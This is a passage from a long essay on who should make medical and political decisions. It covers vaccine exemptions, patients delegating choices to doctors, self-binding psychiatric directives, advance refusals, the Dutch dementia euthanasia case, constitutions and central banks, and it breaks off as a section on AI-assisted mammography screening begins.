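Childs argued that if Maine can excuse some children for medical reasons, it can also excuse his son. A similar challenge involves an Amish school in New York, which the state fined $20,000 in 2022. According to WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*, a federal appeals court ruled against the Amish for a second time in June 2026, and they have asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Their argument has some force, because a child who is unvaccinated for medical reasons can spread measles just as easily as one whose parents object on religious grounds. The best reply is that the vaccine would injure the medically exempt child, and that only a few children can go unvaccinated before everyone's risk rises.

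Maine's penalty is also heavier than the one the European court approved. Czech children missed nursery school, while Childs's son has missed ordinary school since August and his father is paying for remote lessons. Keeping an unvaccinated child out of class during an outbreak directly protects the other pupils, but keeping him out for his whole childhood needs a stronger justification. The strength of that justification depends on how close the local vaccination rate is to the threshold.

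The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counts 84 state bills to loosen vaccine requirements or widen exemptions in the year to July 2026, and 18 to tighten them. Only two became law, and both made minor changes. One lets certain nurses in New Hampshire sign exemption forms.

### Who should decide?

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, argues for giving expert institutions more power than the Cambridge board had. In a limited epistocracy, an institution with specialised knowledge of a subject, such as public health, can issue binding orders within that subject, and its authority comes from its expertise rather than from elected officials. By her definition, a system in which Congress merely takes a health agency's advice when it writes a law is still democratic, as was the system in Cambridge.

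Jeffrey argues that such institutions can solve complicated problems that neither voters nor politicians understand, and can act quickly in an emergency because they already have procedures for working together. She would require them to leave citizens some choice by issuing orders that people can obey in more than one way. OSHA did something like this when it accepted a weekly test and a mask in place of a vaccine.

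She also thinks limited epistocracy avoids the problem of identifying political experts, because non-experts largely agree about who the scientific experts are. American vaccine policy now shows little such agreement. Many states used to rely on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a federal panel of vaccine advisers, when deciding which vaccines to require or pay for. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, replaced its members in 2025. KFF (2026) reports that by March 2026, 30 states had stopped using federal recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines. Several have turned to doctors' associations such as the American Academy of Pediatrics.

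Jeffrey could reply that this happened because a politician controlled the panel. She suggests that the heads of expert agencies should earn their posts through qualifications that other experts have assessed. This rule would have protected the old panel from Kennedy, but it would also protect a panel that had gone badly wrong. In the 1920s, a eugenics board chosen by leading eugenicists would have approved Carrie Buck's operation, and voters could not have removed its members.

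Legislative control is the obvious remedy, and Robert Veatch's point about doctors supports it even when the experts are right about the science. Whether preventing some cases of chickenpox is worth keeping children out of school is a value judgment, and legislators who get it wrong have to face the voters. But elected legislators can also misuse compulsion, as Virginia's did when they passed the sterilisation law upheld in *Buck*.

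Legislatures are also slow, and Massachusetts could not sensibly have passed a new statute each time smallpox reached a town. Its law let local boards decide when vaccination was necessary, while legislators set the penalty and exempted children whom a doctor had certified as unfit for vaccination. This arrangement seems best to me, provided the statute also specifies how serious a danger must be before the agency can act. A phrase like "necessary for the public health" leaves that value judgment to the agency.

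Florida's health department is now trying to use delegated power to remove vaccine requirements. CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* reports that the department made the rules requiring four vaccines, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, and can repeal them. The requirements for measles, polio and several other vaccines are in a statute, and no legislator filed a bill to repeal them in 2026, although the governor wanted one. The state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, says he wants to put parents in charge of their children's healthcare.

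Families with medically fragile children have challenged the plan, and two doctors' groups have joined them. Florida Phoenix's *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two* (2026) reports that the challengers accuse the department of exceeding the authority the legislature gave it, and that a hearing is due to begin on 14 December. Opponents of OSHA's vaccine rule made the same argument in 2022. People on both sides seem to trust whichever body currently agrees with them, which is a good reason to settle the limits of an agency's power before anyone knows how the agency will use it.

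## Patients who want the doctor to decide

Many patients want their doctors to make some decisions for them, while keeping the right to take that power back. Legislatures have a similar arrangement with health agencies. The people who went to court over ventilators, amputations and transfusions, by contrast, wanted to decide for themselves.

### What patients say they want

In *Decision Making During Serious Illness* (1992), the Canadian researchers Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan asked 436 people with newly diagnosed cancer and 482 members of the public who should choose a cancer patient's treatment. Participants sorted cards that described different roles. Fifty-nine percent of the patients wanted their doctors to choose, while 64 percent of the public thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer.

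Degner later turned the cards into the Control Preferences Scale, which many studies now use. As *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* sets it out, a patient can prefer to:

1. choose the treatment herself
2. choose it after seriously considering her doctor's opinion
3. share the responsibility with her doctor
4. have the doctor choose after seriously considering her opinion
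5. leave every decision to the doctor

Researchers usually call the last two roles passive, but that word doesn't fit a patient who expects her doctor to take her opinion seriously.

Healthy people seem to underestimate how much they would want to defer to a doctor. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* describes an American survey of 2,383 adults who had never had cancer, in which 8 percent said they would want a passive role if they got it. In the 31 studies of cancer patients that *Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement* reviewed, the median share who wanted a passive role was 27 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different populations, but it suggests that doctors shouldn't rely on what a patient said when she was well about the role she would want.

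People can want to hear their options and still want the doctor to decide. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson, Kao and colleagues, 2005) asked a representative sample of 2,765 American adults about the two preferences separately. Ninety-six percent preferred doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, and 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. At least 48 percent must therefore have wanted both, which is almost everyone who wanted the doctor to decide. Their answers give no support to doctors who hide a diagnosis.

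Preferences have shifted since Degner and Sloan's study. *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, a review of 115 studies, found that most patients wanted to share decisions with their doctors in 50 percent of the studies from before 2000 and 71 percent of the later ones. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023) combined 33 studies with a total of 17,197 cancer patients and found a further move towards active roles over the previous decade, with no difference between patients under and over 65.

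The meta-analysis concludes that a large majority of patients now prefers an active role, but that majority probably includes patients who want to share the decision. In the review of 31 studies, a median of 46 percent of patients wanted to share the decision and only 25 percent wanted to make it themselves. *Cancer patients’ preferred and perceived level of involvement in treatment decision-making*, a survey of about 4,020 people, found that roughly a third preferred patient-led decisions, a third shared decisions and a third doctor-led decisions.

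Patients' answers also depend on how specific the question is. According to *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, patients often wanted a passive role in 12 of 29 samples when researchers asked about treatment in general, but in only 2 of 22 when they asked about a specific treatment, such as breast cancer surgery. A woman who says her doctor should decide may change her mind when she learns that one option is losing a breast.

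### From a right to a duty

Carl Schneider, an American law professor, drew on surveys like these and on patients' memoirs in *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998). He accepts that patients have a right to make their own medical decisions, but objects that many bioethicists had turned this right into a duty. Patients can have good reasons for not wanting this duty. They may be exhausted and frightened, and they may think, often correctly, that the doctor would choose better.

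Medical knowledge doesn't always make the duty to decide easier to bear. Franz Ingelfinger, a specialist in diseases of the gullet and a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, developed cancer where the gullet meets the stomach. In "Arrogance" (1980), he recalled that his doctor friends gave him contradictory advice about further treatment after surgery. He and his family, which included other doctors, grew increasingly distressed. Then a friend told him, "What you need is a doctor." He took this advice and felt immense relief.

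The usual reply to Schneider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Beauchamp and Childress, is that informed consent is a right and not a duty, so a patient may waive it. This answers him in theory, but waiving it is harder in practice. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* (Davies and Parker, 2022) quotes guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. If a patient asks her doctor to decide, the Council wants him to explain that she should still understand her options. It also says that nobody else can make a decision for an adult who has capacity. A British patient can therefore always follow her doctor's advice, but she cannot formally hand him the decision, so Schneider's charge fits this guidance fairly well.

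The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that where adults normally choose for themselves, someone who doesn't may seem to lack the competence or standing of an adult. Davies and Parker answer that a diner who can't face the menu and asks a friend to order for her hasn't judged herself incompetent. Ingelfinger certainly didn't think himself incompetent when he let a doctor decide for him.

A patient can let her doctor weigh the options, which spares her the work and the fear of having chosen badly. But she still has to tell him what matters to her if she wants a decision that suits her. A doctor choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, for example, needs to know how much the patient fears an early death. If she doesn't tell him, he will have to guess or go by his own priorities.

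### Trust, relatives and families

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that bioethics has emphasised choice at the expense of trust. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), she argues that what is called patient autonomy in medicine often amounts to a right to accept or refuse whatever treatment is offered. A patient who signs a long form that she can't follow gains little from it. She needs trustworthy doctors and hospitals, and a way to tell which ones are trustworthy.

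Trust and choice needn't compete. *How Patients' Trust Relates to Their Involvement in Medical Care* (Trachtenberg, Dugan and Hall, 2005), which reports a telephone survey of Americans, advises doctors not to assume that an assertive patient distrusts them, and suggests that promoting trust is unlikely to make doctors paternalistic. But trust can be misplaced, and many of the Chicago patients whose doctors hid their cancer from them around 1961 may have trusted those doctors completely. Patients need a way to discover such deception, and a right to ask questions and go elsewhere helps.

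O'Neill largely agrees. In "Some Limits of Informed Consent" (2003), she argues that consent procedures are valuable because they assure patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Patients should therefore control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent. Her view is more an account of when it is safe to let someone else decide than an objection to the patient's final say.

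Other critics object to the idea of a patient deciding alone. Feminist philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), argue that people become able to make their own decisions through their relationships, and often need other people's help to keep doing so. Cancer patients' experience fits this. In the studies covered by *Preferred and actual involvement of caregivers in oncologic treatment decision-making*, a median of 72 percent of patients said a caregiver, such as a relative, had taken part in the decision. The caregivers' most important role was to listen and give emotional support.

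But if a patient needs her sister's help to think, it doesn't follow that her sister should decide. Relational accounts give the doctor a good reason to invite the sister in, but also a reason to see the patient alone if the sister is pressuring her, as church elders may pressure a Jehovah's Witness.

Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, would give relatives a larger part in the decision. His "Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination" (1997) contrasts the Western idea that the patient decides with an East Asian idea, rooted in Confucian ethics, that the patient and her family should decide together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument for letting families decide: relatives know the patient well, and there are several of them, so Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour their judgment.

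Whether a vote among relatives chooses better than the patient depends on how much better she knows her own good than they do. Suppose she has a 70 percent chance of choosing what is best for her, and each relative has a 60 percent chance. If three relatives judge independently and vote, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. It takes seven relatives to do better than she does, and their majority is right about 71 percent of the time. Real relatives talk to each other and share fears, so their judgments are not independent, and adding relatives improves the vote less than Condorcet's jury theorem implies.

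Fan can argue, without claiming that families are more accurate, that giving the patient a veto presupposes the individualism he rejects, and that some patients would consider deciding alone an insult to their families. That is a serious point, but people within one culture want different things. *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making* found that nearly two-thirds of the Chinese cancer patients had little wish to control the decision, yet almost three-quarters wanted information and a part in the discussion, and 35 percent wanted an active role throughout. *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* found that 40.5 percent of 200 patients preferred a passive role and 24.5 percent preferred an active one.

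A rule that let every family decide would override patients who want to decide for themselves. If the decision belongs to the patient, those who prefer Fan's arrangement can still delegate it to their families.

### Taking the decision back

Davies and Parker propose a formal way for a patient to appoint her doctor to make a particular decision. He would find out what she values and then choose for her, but she could take the decision back at any stage. They want the appointment to be formal because casual remarks are easy to misread. If a doctor recommends one of two treatments and the patient says "You choose", she may be accepting his recommendation or asking him to take over.

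A biased doctor might push a vulnerable patient into this arrangement, so Davies and Parker suggest that a colleague, an ethics board or a relative could check the appointment. They cite evidence of racial bias in medical decisions, and in Levinson and colleagues' survey, African-American and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want doctors to decide. Some of the patients most willing to defer may therefore be at the greatest risk from bias.

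The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arrangement a "waiveable waiver". The patient in effect tells her doctor to decide for her unless she asks to resume control. She can waive much of her right to hear about risks in the same way. But arguably she can't give up the power to withdraw her permission for what others do to her body. Volunteers in a clinical trial, for example, may leave at any point, whatever they signed. Mill similarly argued that a man's contract to sell himself into slavery shouldn't be enforced. He reasoned that we respect a man's contracts because we respect his freedom, and that freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

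To see why it matters whether patients can take back a doctor's authority to decide for them, suppose Anna and Beth each tell the same excellent surgeon to make all their medical decisions. Anna is free to change her mind, but Beth has signed a contract that allows the hospital to treat her by force if she changes her mind. Neither objects, and both get the same treatment and recover. Has Beth still lost something by giving up the right to change her mind?

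Beth was at greater risk from a mistake by the surgeon, because she couldn't have stopped him. That risk matters with real surgeons, but less so the better the surgeon is.

Beth also had to predict what she would want later, which is hard. Almost all the patients with advanced cancer interviewed for *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life* struggled to pick one role from the Control Preferences Scale, and could imagine wanting different roles for different decisions. *Practical recommendations for the implementation of shared decision-making in multiple myeloma care* advises doctors to keep asking, because patients' wishes vary with their mood, the stage of the disease and their experience of earlier treatment. This is a reason to let Beth take back the surgeon's authority to decide, even if he never makes a medical mistake. It would disappear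 only if he could also foresee her changes of mind and allow for them.

Even then, Beth would be under the surgeon's control in a way that Anna isn't. He has to stop when Anna tells him to, unless he can persuade her to go on, but he is allowed to have Beth tied down if she tells him to stop. He may be far too kind to do that, but Beth still depends on his kindness, and freedom from domination means not having to depend on it.

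Beth could reply that she chose this and that stopping her is paternalistic. But the law can let her follow the surgeon's advice every day for the rest of her life. It only needs to forbid him from using force on her when she says no. Most patients lose very little under that rule. The exception is someone who expects a future illness to distort her judgment and wants others to hold her to her earlier choice.

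Anna's right has limits too. She can't withdraw her consent while she is under anaesthetic, and she can't get back an organ the surgeon has removed. The right is also worth little if she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Davies and Parker consider whether a patient who can take back control must receive some minimum of information. It seems her doctor should at least tell her when a major decision is coming and ask whether she still wants him to make it. He can do that without describing risks she has asked not to hear about.

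### Voters and their representatives

Voters also delegate decisions when they elect representatives to settle thousands of questions that most voters never study. *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* reports that most studies conclude the public wants to be consulted on health policy but would mostly leave the final decision to doctors, officials or other experts. Similarly, Levinson and colleagues' respondents wanted to hear the options but leave the choice to their doctor.

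Electing a representative is a revocable delegation because voters can replace her at the next election. Democracies don't let citizens sign away the vote itself. But a voter's power to revoke is weaker than Anna's, since the voter has to wait for the election and then needs enough other people to agree.

A formally temporary delegation can also become permanent. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament for four years. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party, and in 1937 a parliament they controlled renewed the act. Whoever receives the power, whether a person, a committee or a machine, must not also control the means of taking it back. Ms B had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the hospital that would not switch off her ventilator also controlled her access to doctors who would.

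Giving up the vote permanently would also bind people who never agreed to it. Suppose 52 percent of citizens, the same share that would leave final medical decisions to their doctors, vote to hand all policy to a panel of experts permanently. The majority may be entitled to give up their own say, but they would also give up everyone else's, including that of children not yet born. They could fairly outvote the minority on a plan to follow the panel's advice for now, because the minority could still campaign to end it, but a permanent transfer would remove that chance.

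The surveys show that many adults would be content to let an expert decide, so an ideal of the citizen or patient that requires everyone to decide everything requires something many people don't want. When a patient asks her doctor to decide, he gains limited authority over her treatment from her request, not from his medical training. If the training were enough, doctors would have the same authority over patients who want to decide for themselves, since they know just as much about those patients' illnesses.

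## Self-binding directives and refusals made in advance

People with bipolar disorder have periods of depression and mania. A manic person may hardly sleep, spend money she doesn't have, and feel so well that she sees no reason to accept treatment. Between episodes she can usually make decisions as well as anyone else. One Dutch patient, while well, wrote instructions that if she became manic or stopped taking her medicine, staff should admit her to hospital at once and give her a drug she had named, even if she objected. Her psychologist said that waiting for medication could double her recovery time (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

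Her instructions are a self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A patient who lets her doctor decide can take the decision back whenever she likes, but this patient asked her doctors not to let her do that.

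### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, and revised it in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, and Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) describe how it works:

1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive together with the professional who treats her. An independent doctor checks that she has capacity.
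2. She states what will trigger the directive, which treatment she wants, how long it may last and when it must stop. She also names a contact person and says how long the document is valid.
3. When the trigger occurs, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
4. To change or cancel the directive, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it, so she can't cancel it while she lacks capacity.

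The main attraction of a self-binding directive is that treatment can start earlier. Without one, compulsory care is allowed only if nothing else would eliminate serious harm, according to the Dutch guide *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that she never became ill enough to meet that standard, so a hospital could not have admitted her.

In practice the courts are often too slow, because authorisation can take more than four weeks and mania can develop within days. Few patients have a directive, and doctors rarely treat anyone under one. Van Melle and colleagues support a faster procedure, in which the patient's psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

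It can also be hard to tell whether the trigger has occurred. One patient's sister phoned the clinic to say that the patient was becoming ill. The staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

An early trigger for admission catches more episodes but causes more false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a patient has ten manic episodes over several years. If her trigger is two nights without sleep, staff catch nine of the episodes but also admit her needlessly six times. If the trigger is a week of reckless spending, they catch five and admit her needlessly once. The first trigger catches four more episodes but also causes five more needless admissions. She should choose it if missing an episode is more than 1.25 times as bad for her as a needless stay in hospital. Psychiatrists can help her estimate the numbers,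 but she has to compare the two harms herself.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was about people stating in advance that they want their care plan followed even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, and 10 percent thought it was not.

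In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons given by 565 people with the condition. Of the 463 who supported the directives, 89 percent said that illness distorted their thinking, and only 13 percent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter had already given staff permission to detain her and said that this "gives back the power to me".

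Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40 percent said that what they think when ill can be valid too. One enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Another wrote that a person has the right to make bad decisions "even when I'm mad."

The survey probably overstates support. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed it, and the question began with the claim that some people think self-binding statements are a good idea. The question also did not mention force, and a respondent who wanted doctors to respect her *refusal* of a drug could have said yes. According to van Melle and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents wanted a self-binding clause when asked about their own plans.

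Past detention does not seem to have turned people against self-binding directives. Among those who gave reasons, 36 percent of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 percent of opponents. An earlier paper on the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

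### Nancy Hargrave's refusal

A patient can also use an advance directive to refuse psychiatric treatment. Nancy Hargrave had paranoid schizophrenia and had been in the Vermont State Hospital several times. In 1997 the state twice sought permission to medicate her against her will. She was found competent to refuse at the first hearing but not at the second, so staff medicated her, although there was no emergency. In April 1999, while she was out of hospital, she signed a document naming someone to decide for her if she lost capacity. In it she refused antipsychotics, all other psychiatric drugs and electroconvulsive therapy.

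A 1998 Vermont law could make this refusal temporary. It let doctors ask a family court for permission to medicate patients whom the state had committed to hospital. If a patient had refused the drugs in advance, the court had to wait while staff followed her directive for 45 days. If she had not improved significantly by then and was still incompetent, the court could disregard the directive.

Hargrave sued, and in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the law discriminated against people with mental illness. If a physically ill patient became just as incompetent, the state could override her directive only by having a probate court appoint a guardian. Vermont argued that the patients covered by its law were dangerous. The judges replied that the state could commit people who endangered only themselves, and that time in hospital might have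 made other patients less dangerous.

The ruling is about equal treatment, and it leaves states some room to override advance refusals. The judges said Vermont could require more capacity of everyone who signs a directive. It could also let courts override *any* incompetent patient's directive if following it would substantially burden the state's interests. Hargrave had revoked her directive by the time of the ruling, but the case continued on behalf of other patients.

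Paul Appelbaum, of the MacArthur study, warned in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and the Treatment of Committed Patients* (2004) that the ruling could create patients who were "permanently untreatable". *Hargrave v. Vermont and the Quality of Care* adds that earlier rights to refuse psychiatric drugs had worked only because someone could override the refusals. This worry is serious because a patient might spend years on a locked ward after refusing, while she was well, the only drug that could get her out.

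German law accepts that risk. According to Gloeckler and colleagues, German hospitals may detain someone who endangers others, but may not treat her against a valid advance refusal. Dutch doctors can override such a refusal if the patient meets the conditions for compulsory treatment. A Dutch patient can, however, bind her doctors to treat her under conditions she has chosen, whereas German law does not let patients authorise compulsory treatment in this way.

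It would be reasonable to let patients make both self-binding directives and advance refusals, but to make the refusals easier to cancel. If Hargrave had refused drugs both when well and when ill, forcing them on her would have gone against both refusals. If a patient who refused a drug in advance asks for it when she is ill, giving it to her is much less troubling. German law allows for this by letting patients revoke a directive without formalities.

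### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

England and Wales have no special law on self-binding directives. A patient can write down the symptoms at which she would want to be admitted to hospital, but Scholten and colleagues point out that two doctors and a specialist social worker still have to agree that she needs admission.

The Mental Health Act 2025 will encourage patients to write such instructions in an advance choice document. Health bodies will have to tell patients about these documents (Royal College of Psychiatrists, 2026) and help people create them (British Institute of Human Rights, *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025*). They will also have to consider the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital, when a patient may still remember what helped her. But the Act does not create a Dutch-style procedure for compulsory treatment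 based on the patient's own instructions.

The duties to inform and help patients are not yet in force. The sections that took effect in February and April 2026 deal with other matters, and as of July the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy had no timetable for the rest. The charity Rethink Mental Illness expects the Act's main provisions to start in 2027 at the earliest, with the changes spread over ten years.

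### Margo and her earlier self

A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode and can then say whether she still agrees with her directive. Someone with advanced dementia will not recover, which makes it harder to say whether her earlier or current wishes should count.

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She liked reading mysteries, although she seemed to jump around in the book at random, and she painted much the same picture over and over. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

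In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia. He imagines that she had signed a document, while well, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin argues that her doctors should withhold the antibiotics. In his view, the right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values. Margo has lost that ability, so he thinks her present wishes can't cancel a decision she made when she had it. He calls her right to have the earlier decision respected *precedent autonomy*.

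Dworkin also thinks that treating Margo would be bad for her. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. If Margo had dreaded ending her life in dementia, keeping her alive would harm her critical interests, even though she has forgotten them and enjoys her days.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who had criticised Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that Margo's pneumonia should be treated. She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin assumes about whether their lives form a coherent whole. She adds that a healthy person may know little about living with dementia, and that once Margo finds out, she can no longer revise her instructions. Dementia may also change someone so much that whoever signed the directive was deciding for a different person.

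The argument about identity is hard to accept, because if Margo is no longer the woman who signed the directive, it is unclear why she should keep that woman's savings or husband. The argument about information is stronger. The judge in Ms B's case rejected a similar argument about rehabilitation, but Ms B could have changed her mind if she had tried rehabilitation and liked it.

Precedent autonomy works better for self-binding directives than for Dworkin's example of Margo, whose document depends on a single guess about an experience she had never had. One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that she learned more each time she became ill and added it to her self-binding directive.

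### The woman in The Hague

In 2016 a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia was living in a nursing home in The Hague. Years earlier she had signed a statement asking for euthanasia if she had to live in such a home, but the statement also said this should happen when she thought the time was right. In the home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was not yet time. A geriatrician put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she stirred and tried to get up during the final injection, her family held her down.

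Prosecutors accused the doctor of murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish that the woman wanted to die, according to DutchNews' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020). A district court cleared her in 2019, and the case went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the decision. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, under these conditions:

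- The request must specifically cover advanced dementia, though the doctor may interpret it in the light of other evidence of what the patient intended.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.
- The doctor should normally consult two independent doctors.
- The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described in her request.

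The Dutch Bishops' Conference (2020) objected that the woman's statement was unclear about timing and might no longer have expressed her will. The objection is strong because the statement seemed to let her choose the moment, and she could no longer do so. Letting a doctor interpret an unclear request gives the doctor some of the power the patient had kept for herself.

The Supreme Court also said that a doctor may sedate the patient first, in case she behaves unpredictably. That may spare her distress, but it removes her last chance to show that she doesn't want to die. A doctor who plans to sedate her should therefore look for signs of this over several days beforehand, together with someone who knows her well.

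Dutch law permits less than Dworkin would. Euthanasia for Margo would be illegal, whatever she had signed, because she was happy. A doctor may act on an earlier request only if the patient is also suffering now, and no doctor has to. Such cases are rare. Fewer than 20 had occurred between 2002, when the Netherlands legalised euthanasia, and the 2019 trial, according to Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases*.

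### Why this isn't ordinary paternalism

If a manic patient is not yet ill enough for ordinary compulsory care, Dutch law lets a psychiatrist seek permission to treat her against her will only if she has signed a self-binding directive. His power then comes from her earlier decision rather than from his expertise, as it does when any patient asks her doctor to decide.

Her decision also limits what he may do. Another Dutch patient used her directive to rule out a particular hospital because she knew too many people there. A paternalistic doctor might send her there anyway if it had the best ward, whereas one who follows her directive has to look elsewhere. (Patients can't order whatever they like, though. One asked for biperiden, a drug for side effects, in place of an antipsychotic and did not get it.)

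Critics call self-binding directives "self-paternalism" because they let a healthy person impose her judgment on her ill self. But if the patient has lost capacity, the doctor is following her instructions rather than his own view of what is good for her, and he isn't overriding a competent refusal.

The criticism is more serious if she still has capacity. A directive is most useful at the first signs of illness, when she is most likely to be able to decide for herself. Some writers would let doctors enforce it anyway. But most respondents in the Bipolar UK survey seemed to assume that doctors would act only after a patient had lost capacity, and Scholten and colleagues think that overriding a competent refusal is impermissible. That seems right, because a competent patient can withdraw her permission, although it means that some patients will become manic while their doctors wait.

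### Constitutions bind other people

The political theorist Jon Elster made the comparison between a constitution and a self-binding directive famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On this view, citizens in calm times forbid their government to jail people without trial because they know that they may want it to do so in a panic. Elster largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others.

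Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, and that a government which kept expiring would be unstable. His reply is a good reason for laws to stay in force until someone repeals them, but a weaker reason for making them hard to repeal.

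A Dutch patient can cancel her directive under the same conditions that applied when she made it, whereas the US Constitution is harder to change than it was to adopt. Nine of the thirteen states were enough to bring it into force, and New York's convention approved it by only 30 votes to 27. An amendment now needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, normally, and then the support of three quarters of the states, so thirteen states with less than 5 percent of the population between them could block one.

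Later voters may also be competent to decide. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious belief after long uncertainty. She locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, with instructions not to return it. Later she has doubts and asks for it back. A friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument she is having with herself, rather than protecting her from madness. Waldron thinks entrenched constitutional rights are often like this, because citizens disagree about rights even when they are calm and well informed.

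The case for entrenchment is strongest for rules that keep later voters able to decide, such as those that require regular elections and protect free speech. If a majority abolished elections, the next majority could not vote to restore them. This argument doesn't justify entrenching a tax rate, since later voters can change a bad tax as long as they still have elections.

### Independent central banks

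Central banks are a closer analogy, because governments can foresee a particular temptation. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed a simple version in 1983. Let *π* be inflation and *πᵉ* the inflation that people expect when they agree their wages. Suppose the loss to society is

*π*²/2 − *b*(*π* − *πᵉ*)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the temporary gain in employment when inflation is higher than people expected, and *b* measures how valuable that gain is.

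Once people have agreed their wages, the government can no longer change *πᵉ*, so it minimises the loss by choosing *π* = *b*. But people can work this out and will expect inflation of *b*. If *b* is 4, inflation is 4 percent, employment does not rise because nobody is surprised, and the loss is 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, and people believed it, the loss would be zero. One way to do this is to let an independent central bank set interest rates.

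Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. That fits the theory, but countries whose voters dislike inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent.

The government in this example resembles the bipolar patient in that it would defeat its own aims if it kept the power to choose later. But Ulysses had only himself tied to the mast, while the government's choice also affects other people. When a central bank raises interest rates, some people lose their jobs and others earn more on their savings, and many of them never voted for an independent bank.

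Ordinary laws also bind people who voted against them, so it matters how easily voters can take back the power they have delegated. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it, and Parliament can end the arrangement with an ordinary law. A British voter who thinks keeping prices stable has put too many people out of work can campaign for a government that will change the target. Changing the European Central Bank's basic mandate requires a treaty amendment that every EU member state has to ratify, so a French voter who wants a different mandate needs the agreement of 26 other countries.

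## AI that diagnoses disease and predicts patients' choices

One reason to let patients refuse treatment is that doctors make mistakes. That reason would carry little weight if software could diagnose a patient's illness almost perfectly and predict her choices better than her family could. Her right to refuse would then have to rest on her having the final say over her own body. No software can do both yet, but it is closer to making such diagnoses than to predicting choices that well.

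### AI in real clinics

The largest trial so far tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to either this double reading or screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans so that radiologists could read some of them once instead of twice.

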